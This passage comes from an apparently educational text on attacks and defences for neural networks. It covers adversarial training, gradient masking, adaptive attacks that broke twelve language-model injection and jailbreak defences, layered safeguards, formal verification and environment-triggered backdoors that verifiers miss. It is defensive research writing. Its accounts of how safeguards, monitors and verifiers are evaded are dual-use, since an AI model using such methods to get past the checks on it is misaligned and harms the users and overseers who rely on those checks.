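A separate program, the monitor, allows an outside action only if everything that controls that action has a high enough level. Suppose the user's request has level 3, a web page has level 1 and an action requires level 3. The user can order the action directly, but a command that combines the request with text from the page has level 1, so the monitor blocks it. Because the number of levels is finite, Shkolnikov could prove by checking every case that untrusted text cannot authorise an action. The proof also covers chains of any length,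 since combining sources never raises the level.

The guarantee assumes that the operator labels the sources correctly and that nobody has tampered with the monitor or the program that carries out actions. It assumes nothing about the language model, so it holds even if the model has a backdoor. The model cannot authorise an action because the monitor does not use the model's output to decide whether to allow one. The drawback is that no web page or document can trigger an action by itself, even a legitimate one.

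The proof does not cover the text of the answer. To protect the text, Shkolnikov has the model rewrite each less trusted source as plain factual statements without commands, then labels each source with its trust level. With Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, this raised the measured rate of resistance to injections from 27% to 94% and lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 4%. The rate was 87% against attacks that adapted to the defence.

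None of these designs checks whether untrusted text is true. A forged email might warn the satellite operator of a collision without containing any instruction to the model. The assistant could summarise the email accurately and name the sender, but someone who believed the warning might still move a satellite that was in no danger.

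## Why defences fail against attackers who adapt

Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against the attacks described so far. Many worked in their developers' tests but later failed against *adaptive attacks*, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. For image classifiers, adversarial training has held up best, because it generates new attacks against the network throughout training.

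### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it in 2017, lowers the average loss on the worst altered version of each picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The maximum is the attacker's problem, and the minimum is ordinary training. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, used typical settings for CIFAR-10. One step of such training works as follows:

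1. Take 128 pictures with their correct labels.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and attack each picture with ten rounds of projected gradient descent. Each round changes every value by up to 2 brightness steps, and the total change stays within 8.
3. Run the network on the altered pictures and compute the average loss against the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters, and shift each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
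5. Discard the altered pictures and attack the next 128 using the updated network.

The fourth step treats the altered pictures as fixed, although new parameters would change which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this simplification when the attack has found the true maximum. In practice the attack finds only a good approximation, so the network may remain vulnerable to stronger alterations the attack missed.

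For a linear model the inner problem has an exact answer. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and a score of $w \cdot x + b$,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) = y\,(w\cdot x+b) - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

For the earlier model with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, the last term is the 0.96 drop that made the model miss the satellite. Adversarial training therefore favours models whose weights have a small total size, and these models have to rely on the pixel values that carry the strongest evidence.

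The main drawback is computing time. With 50,000 training pictures, 100 passes through the data take about 39,100 parameter updates. Each update needs ten gradient computations for the attack and one for the parameters, for a total of about 430,000, eleven times as many as in ordinary training. Training with a single-step attack would need only about twice as many as ordinary training, but the network can then become resistant to that attack while remaining vulnerable to attacks with more steps.

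### Robust accuracy and its price

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Three use the model's gradients, and the fourth only queries the model. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might find more errors. A lower limit requires a mathematical proof, which certified defences provide.

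The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 59.5% for networks from 2019, 65.9% for 2020, 71.1% for 2023 and 73.7% for 2024, according to ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of RobustBench's documentation. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the top CIFAR-10 score as 75.3%, for MeanSparse, a 2024 network that the documentation puts at 73.1%. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular network, which may account for the difference. On ImageNet, where the perturbation limit is only 4/255, the leading network has a robust accuracy of 62.1%. When Bunzel analysed the ranking in July 2026, it contained no network newer than 2024.

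The 73.7% network came from a study of scaling by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They measured how robust accuracy depends on network size, the amount of training data and the quality of computer-generated training pictures. One of their networks beat the previous record with about 20% less training computation. But from curves fitted to their results, they predicted that robust accuracy would grow slowly and level off near 90%, however much computation engineers added. Slow growth is consistent with the theorems on how much data and how many parameters robustness can require.

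Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people some of the altered pictures that fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some of the allowed changes alter a 32-by-32-pixel picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Some of the remaining errors are therefore due to a flaw in the test. But the human study was small, and current networks still score well below 90%.

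Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared the 186 networks in the ranking with ordinary networks of the same or a related design:

| Test | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
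| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes. About half the comparisons use an ordinary network of a related design, because nobody had published a score for one of exactly the same design. If only exact matches are counted, the losses become 7.9, 4.0, 14.0 and 8.5 points, so the use of related designs explains little of the loss except on CIFAR-100. The published scores also come from networks trained in different ways, which makes any single comparison less reliable than the averages.

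Defences now cause a smaller loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. The mean accuracy of the defended ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. Engineers have not eliminated the loss so far, and the dispute over the trade-off theorems is about whether they can. The leading defended CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary network misclassifies 0.5%. An operator who expects few attacks could reasonably decide that the defence is not worth the extra errors.

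### Protection against one kind of change

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. In a linear model, the most that an attacker can lower the score depends on how the budget measures distance:

$$L_\infty:\; \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|, \qquad L_2:\; \varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}, \qquad L_1:\; \varepsilon\max_i |w_i|.$$

The $L_1$ distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker can concentrate an $L_1$ budget on the few values that matter most. Suppose two models both give a picture a score of 0.5:

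| Model | Score after an $L_\infty$ attack of 8/255 | Score after an $L_1$ attack of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 weights of size 0.01 | −0.46 | 0.38 |
| 50 weights of size 0.06 | 0.41 | −0.22 |

Training against $L_\infty$ changes favours the model with 50 weights, and that model fails under the $L_1$ attack.

Trained networks show the same pattern. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 30 defended networks under several distances, using 1,000 pictures for each test. These are the robust accuracies of seven of them under the team's largest combination of attacks:

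| Data | Distance used in training | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_1$ | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_0$ (number of changed pixels) | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | $L_\infty$ | 8.1% | 4.8% | 45.3% |
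| ImageNet | $L_\infty$ | 40.7% | 31.3% | 51.3% |

The budgets were 12, 0.5 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 40, 3 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The networks in the top two rows have the same design and come from the same research group, so the distance used in training is the most likely cause of the gap between 4.4% and 43.6%. Other factors also matter, because the two ImageNet networks were both trained against $L_\infty$ changes, yet one kept far more of its robustness under the other distances. Scionis and colleagues did not isolate these factors.

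An attacker who can choose among the distances does better still. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) presents a defence that combines several specialised networks, and counts a picture as correctly classified only if it withstands $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks. By this measure, the defence's accuracy was 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 15.9% and 37.5% for the best earlier method tested. Its CIFAR-100 accuracy under $L_1$ attacks alone was 28.4%, so many of the pictures that withstood those attacks were misclassified under $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ attacks.

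The ranking of networks by robust accuracy depends on the size of the attacker's budget, $\varepsilon$, as well as on the distance used to measure it. As $\varepsilon$ grows, robust accuracy falls faster for some networks than for others, so their order can change. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $L_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. A network's rank at the standard $L_2$ budget of 0.5 is therefore a poor guide to its rank at a much smaller or larger one.

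A model that withstands small deliberate changes to its inputs may still fail when conditions change. In an example from RobustBench's documentation, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of pictures correctly under heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an exception, since adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, according to the same documentation. But it would be the wrong defence for an operator whose cameras often face fog.

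### Gradient masking

Many failed defences made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the model's errors in place. This is called *gradient masking*. Suppose the two-pixel edge detector first rounds each brightness to the nearest 10. At $a = 100$ and $b = 70$ the score is still 10, but a tiny change to either pixel no longer affects it, so every slope is zero and projected gradient descent does not move. Yet changing the pixels to 94 and 76 makes the detector round them to 90 and 80, which lowers the score to −10 and hides the edge. The same change also hides the edge without rounding, so rounding has only disabled the method of finding it.

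Masking can occur even when the model's answers are exactly the same as before. Let a two-class model turn its score $s$ into a probability for the correct class after multiplying it by a constant $k$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-ks}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s} = -\frac{k}{1+e^{ks}}.$$

Multiplying the score by $k$ leaves the decision boundary at $s = 0$. But with $k = 1{,}000$ and $s = 0.5$, the slope is about $10^{-214}$, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. An attacker can recover the direction by dividing the score by $k$.

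If a defence uses rounding, attackers can ignore the rounding when they compute gradients. If it makes random choices, they can average the gradient over many of them. They can also develop the change to the input on a similar model without the defence, or use queries instead of gradients. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes how defences that use an image generator to clean each picture seemed robust until 2025, when researchers computed the gradients through the generator correctly and sampled its random choices properly.

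Test results suggest masking when an attack with many steps does worse than one with a single step, when access to the model's parameters doesn't help the attacker, or when a larger budget makes an attack less successful. Fox and colleagues saw the last of these patterns with Llama 3.2 Vision, though perhaps by chance.

RobustBench generally admits only networks that have usable gradients, use no randomness and do not run an optimisation for each input. Defences that don't meet these conditions often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. The conditions make a standard test more trustworthy, but they exclude some defences that might work.

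A developer can also test for masking directly. Wang turned the nearest-centre layer into a defence that adjusts the centres using another classifier's predictions. A small change can abruptly switch one of those predictions, so Wang warns that an ordinary gradient attack would overstate the defence's robustness. Wang instead developed attacks on two smoother substitutes and added an attack that uses only queries. Under these attacks, the defence raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 74.1% to 76.4%. This result is more credible than one based on gradients alone, but no outside attacker has tried to lower the accuracy.

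### Stronger attacks, smaller gains

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training.

Their paper persuaded many developers to try adaptive attacks on their own defences, but these attacks were often too weak. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen newer defences whose developers had tried such attacks. No single method worked on all thirteen, and the team had to work out why existing attacks failed against each one.

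Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack the same year to catch the more common mistakes automatically. According to Talluri, they retested more than 50 defended models and found robust accuracy lower than claimed in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

The choice of attack still determines how good a defence looks. Gonçalves and colleagues tested A3, a small module that rescales a network's internal outputs, alongside an earlier module called CIFS. All three networks in this table use the same basic design and adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

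| Network | Clean accuracy | Single-step attack | 20-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added module | 85.0% | 57.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| With CIFS | 80.6% | 57.3% | 51.3% | 43.7% |
| With A3 | 84.4% | 62.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% |

A3 appears to add 9.5 points of robust accuracy under the 20-step attack, but the gain falls to 3 points under AutoAttack. An attack designed specifically for A3 might reduce it further. CIFS also appears to help under the 20-step attack, but it slightly lowers robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

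### Twelve defences for language models

By 2025 many developers of language-model defences were again testing against fixed lists of known attacks. In October, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve of these defences with attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others *jailbreaks*, in which users themselves try to make a model produce content its developer prohibits.

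The researchers used four kinds of attacker: a gradient method, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, an automated search that used the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones, and people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. For each defence, they followed the original developers' test procedure where possible and chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to work. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and checked all successful attacks by hand because automatic graders can be fooled too.

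The table gives the share of attempts in which the automated attacks succeeded:

| Kind of defence | Results |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: up to 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
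| A hidden check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Most of the developers had reported that attacks succeeded at rates near zero. For example, only 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign. In a smaller comparison, the automated search succeeded in 69% of the situations, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

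These rates show that a low success rate for known attacks is poor evidence of security. Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5 support this, since the result depended mostly on the strength of the automated attacker. The study's rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the tests and attacks differed, or to predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The study also did not test designs that limit what an injection can do, such as CaMeL, whose protection does not depend on recognising an attack.

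### The order of moves

A developer has to choose a defence before the attacker chooses an attack. Let $S(D,a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $D$, let $A_0$ be the set of attacks the developer tests, and let $A$ be the larger set available to the attacker. Then

$$\max_{a \in A_0} S(D,a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} S(D,a).$$

The developer can measure only the left-hand side, and can keep adjusting $D$ until it is close to zero. Those adjustments may do nothing to stop attacks outside $A_0$. The more closely the developer fits a defence to the test, the less they can learn from the test about the right-hand side.

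Suppose a developer can use one of two filters, each of which completely stops one of two attacks but has no effect on the other. An attacker who knows which filter is in use always succeeds, whereas a developer who knew the attack in advance could always stop it. Choosing a filter at random for each request would stop half the attempts, but an attacker who can try five times would still have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

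Adversarial training reduces the defender's disadvantage by generating new attacks every time the network's parameters change. But the final network is still fixed when a real attacker starts work, and it is protected only against the kind of change to the input used in training. The repaired versions of the Go program KataGo, for example, still lost to newly trained attackers.

Language models are harder to protect with adversarial training. A pixel budget defines which pictures the inner maximisation must search, but nobody has defined as clearly which sentences should leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Searching over text is also less reliable than following an image gradient. The defences MetaSecAlign, StruQ and Circuit Breakers trained models on example attacks without solving either problem. Nasr and colleagues compare them with early image defences, which failed because they used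 fixed or weak attacks in training.

### Detectors and layers of safeguards

A developer can leave the model unchanged and add a detector that blocks suspicious inputs. The detector is usually another neural network, with adversarial examples of its own. An attacker then needs an input that both networks get wrong, and can search for one by adding the detector's loss to the model's. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors of adversarial images. A stricter detection threshold makes the search harder but blocks more legitimate inputs.

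Several layers should help if they fail on different inputs. Suppose two safeguards let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of a set of attacks, and their failures have a correlation of $\rho$. The share that passes both is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two safeguards each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get through. The second safeguard still helps, but much less than a developer who assumed independence would expect.

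In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open language model from 2023. Their attacker knew each safeguard's design and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. For each pair of safeguards, they calculated how closely the two lists of successful requests agreed. As a baseline, they ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguard, and the two lists had a correlation of 0.62.

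No pair of safeguards was clearly more or less correlated than that. The safeguards were therefore not independent, though this may be because some requests are easier to get answered whatever the defence. Request difficulty accounted for 71% of the association among pairs that did not include the guard model, a separate network that classifies requests and answers. These correlations also cannot be used directly in the formula, which assumes that both safeguards receive the same input, because the attacker prepared different text for each safeguard.

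Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked all seven safeguards together. In every comparison precise enough to tell, more attacks succeeded than expected from the separate measurements. The full set also wrongly refused 83% of the harmless test requests, compared with the 60% expected. Many of those requests were chosen because they resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rate in everyday use would be lower.

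A safeguard could perform well on ordinary examples and still fail against the attacker. One simple detector used the model's internal activity to score requests. It scored a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 93% of the time, but it blocked none of the requests that the attacker had altered.

### The value of raising an attacker's cost

Security engineers often reply that a defence can be worthwhile without being unbreakable. Suppose a successful attack is worth $G$ to the attacker, each attempt costs $c$, and an attempt succeeds with probability $p$. An attacker interested only in profit has a reason to try when

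$$pG > c.$$

A defence can deter such an attacker by lowering $p$ or raising $c$, even if some attack would eventually succeed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results give this argument some support, although most of the benefit came from one layer rather than from the number of layers. That layer, the guard model, reduced the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, even though the attacker knew how it worked. An attacker who wanted the answer to one particular request would usually have failed, but trying all 100 requests would still have produced about three answers. The method that rewrites and combines several copies of a request lowered the rate only to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

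A different attack weakened even that result. When another language model rewrote the requests, 19% of them passed the guard model, although this attacker had only a thirtieth of the search budget. Testing a defence against one method of attack can therefore greatly overestimate the effort needed to break it if a more efficient method exists. The experiments also used Vicuna and another open model from 2023, on which attacks succeeded too rarely to measure the correlations precisely, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

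Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, but they object to treating a defence as secure just because breaking it takes moderate effort. Many organisations could run an attack that takes a few days on rented graphics cards, whereas breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone has. Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to attack by often forcing the attacker to change the image more, which people or other checks are more likely to notice. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network can have a robust accuracy of zero at 8/255, but fooling one of the best defended networks often takes a larger change.

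Making attacks harder helps most when each attempt carries a risk for the attacker, for example because the operator can notice repeated failures and block the sender. It helps much less when the attacker can practise on a copy of the system or reuse one successful attack against many targets. The experiments described here measured success rates in controlled tests, and none measured how many real attackers gave up.

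## What formal verification can and cannot guarantee

A failed attack shows only that one search did not find a weakness. *Formal verification* aims to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs that no attacker has tried.

For an image classifier, the property is usually robustness around one picture $x^*$. Let $c$ be the class that the network assigns to that picture, and $f_j(x)$ its score for class $j$. The network is robust there if

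$$f_c(x) - f_j(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } j \neq c \text{ and every } x \text{ with } \|x - x^*\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Robustness requires a network's answer to stay the same, whether or not it is correct. A network that labels a satellite as cloud can be provably robust even though the label is wrong.

A verifier can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". It is *sound* if the property holds whenever it answers "true", so a program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A verifier is *complete* if it answers "true" whenever the property holds, given enough time. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that an ordinary attack can serve as a complete verifier. A program that reports "true" whenever its attack fails will do so for every robust picture. It is not sound, because it also reports "true" when the attack misses an adversarial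 example.

### A proof by cases

The two-pixel edge detector from the first section makes a good example. Leave out its constant of −20 and measure brightness from 0 to 1:

$$y = \max(0,\, a-b) + \max(0,\, b-a), \qquad 0.4 \le a, b \le 0.6.$$

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 0.3. The simplest method is to track the range of every number in the network. Both $a-b$ and $b-a$ lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 0.2, and their sum is at most 0.4. This bound is true but too loose to prove the claim. The sum could reach 0.4 only if $a-b$ were 0.2 and −0.2 at once, but the method does not exclude this case because it treats the two ReLUs separately.

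The engineer can then split the problem on the sign of $a-b$:

- If $a \ge b$, the second ReLU gives zero, so $y = a-b \le 0.2$.
- If $a < b$, the first ReLU gives zero, so $y = b-a \le 0.2$.

These cases cover every allowed input, so $y$ never exceeds 0.2 and the claim is true. No smaller bound holds, because $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$ give exactly 0.2. If the claim had been that $y$ never exceeds 0.1, this input would have been a counterexample.

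*Branch and bound* automates the procedure:

1. Compute a cheap bound for the whole region. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, search for a counterexample. If one turns up, the property is false.
3. If neither step settles the matter, choose a ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative, and split the region into those two cases.
4. Repeat the steps for each part until every part has a proof or one of them has a counterexample.

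Better bounds reduce the need to split. For $z$ between −0.2 and 0.2, $\max(0, z)$ never rises above the straight line $z/2 + 0.1$. The two ReLUs are therefore at most $(a-b)/2 + 0.1$ and $(b-a)/2 + 0.1$. These add up to 0.2, which proves the claim without any splitting. This works because the lines preserve how each ReLU depends on $a$ and $b$. But the bounds are not always this accurate. For $\max(0, a-b) + \max(0, a+b-1)$ over the same inputs, the lines give a bound of 0.3, although the largest possible value is 0.2. Splitting on the signs of both $a-b$ and $a+b-1$, which makes four cases, gives the correct figure.

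### Why the number of cases grows

The inputs to a network's $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ combinations of signs. For 300 ReLUs that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far too many to check one by one. In a small region, most of these inputs usually keep the same sign, so the verifier needs to consider both signs for only a few. As the budget $\varepsilon$ grows, more of them can change sign and the proof becomes harder.

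Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but finding one can be as hard as solving a large class of logic puzzles for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

The proof builds such puzzles into networks. Represent "true" by 1 and "false" by 0, and consider the condition "$p$ or $q$ or $r$". The expression

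$$1 - \max(0,\, 1-p-q-r)$$

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if all are false. A network can add up one such expression for every condition in the puzzle, and further ReLUs can rule out inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The output then reaches the number of conditions only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches that number could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

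This result is a strong reason not to expect a complete verifier that is fast on every network. It concerns the worst case, so it does not show that networks trained on photographs are that hard to verify.

### The 2026 competition

Developers of verifiers have competed every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools, up from seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost.

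A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, scored nothing for no answer, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raised its expected score only if the guess had more than a 93.75% chance of being right. Nobody knew the correct answers to most problems in advance, so the organisers accepted a claimed proof unless another tool produced a valid counterexample.

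The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics cards. It solved 3,164 problems (93.8%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92.1%. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. PyRAT solved 79.4% and NeuralSAT 78.2%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then computes straight-line bounds without splitting, solved 46.0%.

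"Solved" includes finding that a property is false, so 93.8% is not the share of properties that hold. Nearly a third of the problems also came from a single set of very small text classifiers. Without that set, the winner's share falls to 90.9%. Its results varied widely between sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
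| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ImageNet classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet-16, yet 77 of their problems remained unsolved. One reason is that transformers use more complicated functions than ReLU. Another is that the people who proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems had removed those that a simple verifier could already prove.

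Verifiers can also make errors. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. A false proof among these would probably go unnoticed, because the proposers had also removed pictures for which they could find adversarial examples. On other sets, the organisers penalised ACT ten times for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. They penalised α,β-CROWN only once, on a set built with hidden counterexamples. They eventually want every tool to output proofs that a separate program can check.

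### Large networks and narrow properties

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers, five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. Researchers wrote ten rules for these networks in terms of physical quantities. Under one rule, the network must not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and flying towards the aircraft.

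When Katz and colleagues first checked these rules, some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 combinations of rule and network, within a limit of 116 seconds per combination. In 47 of them, the network broke the rule. Even proofs of every rule would cover only the ten situations the rules describe, and would not show that aircraft following the advice never collide.

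VGGNet-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters and takes 150,528 input values. Each of the 18 properties checked on it covers only one picture and small changes to it, in the easiest cases to a single pixel, so the results don't extend to photographs in general. The proofs show that verifiers can handle a very large network when the range of inputs is small enough.

Another set of problems in the competition allowed the camera to move. Verifiers settled 99 of 100 problems about classifying objects in a room, but the allowed movements were tiny, such as 10 micrometres along one axis or 0.00025° of rotation.

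Engineers can make proofs easier by training a network so that its computed bounds stay tight. A network's *certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures it classifies correctly and with proven robustness, a lower limit on its true robust accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, for which α,β-CROWN proved a certified accuracy of 35.5% at a budget of 8/255. The verifier ran out of time on another 1.3% of pictures, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.8%. By comparison, one of the best adversarially trained networks still classified 73.7% of pictures correctly under the strongest attacks. The provable network classified only 57.2% correctly even when the pictures were unaltered. Few of the proofs were unfinished, so most of the gap in robust accuracy comes from what such training does to the network.

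### Randomised smoothing

Another method, *randomised smoothing*, gives guarantees for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. It turns a classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$. To classify a picture, $g$ adds random noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each, and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each pixel value comes from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.

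Suppose that $f$ gives the winning class with probability $p$ when the noise is random, where $p$ is above one half. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no change with an $L_2$ size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell-curve function $\Phi$ used in the theorems on concentration. Moving the picture by a distance $r$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. The worst possible arrangement of errors is again a half-space, so the probability of the winning class cannot fall below

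$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big).$$

This stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$.

For example, let $\sigma = 0.5$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that $f$ answers "satellite" for 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies. The exact value of $p$ is unknown, but a standard statistical calculation shows with 99.9% confidence that it is at least 0.90. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.90)$ is about 1.28, the guaranteed distance is

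$$R = 0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64.$$

If the change is spread evenly across the picture, this allows each value in a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture to change by about three brightness steps. The limit for a 224-by-224-pixel picture is less than half a step.

There is at most a 0.1% chance that the random noise was unrepresentative and the certificate is wrong. An engineer who issued 10,000 certificates at this level could expect up to ten false ones. If the certificate is right, it covers every change within the distance, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the method. The guarantee applies to $g$, not to the original network, and it does not show that the answer is correct.

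Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger distances for pictures that $f$ can still recognise, but $f$ recognises fewer pictures. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of test pictures within an $L_2$ distance of 0.5.

The repeated runs are also slow. At its fastest, Church and Nikolian's pose estimator takes 134 milliseconds per pass on a small computer board, so 10,000 passes would take about 22 minutes. Smoothing would also have to be adapted for poses, because a pose is not a class that can be chosen by majority vote.

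### The proof and the running program

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The computer that runs it uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after every operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic,

$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216 = 0,$$

because the format has no room for 16,777,217. Subtracting the two large numbers first and then adding 1 gives the right answer, 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1.

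Szász and colleagues used such sums as triggers for backdoors. They added units to a network that classifies handwritten digits, so that the sum depended on the computing environment and switched the wrong behaviour on or off. One network classified 98.11% of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics card, scored 0.11% when it received pictures one at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time.

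They then gave the backdoored networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten configurations detected the easiest backdoor that depends on the order of operations, but missed the hardest one and a backdoor triggered by a precision different from the verifier's own. The hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so missing it had no practical effect there, but the precision backdoor did work in practice.

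Other parts of the computing environment can serve as triggers. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) reports that a commercial deep-learning compiler, which converts a model into efficient code, can turn a harmless model into a backdoored one. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), the trigger is the hardware the model runs on. Proofs and tests completed before the model is compiled or run on that hardware can miss the backdoor.

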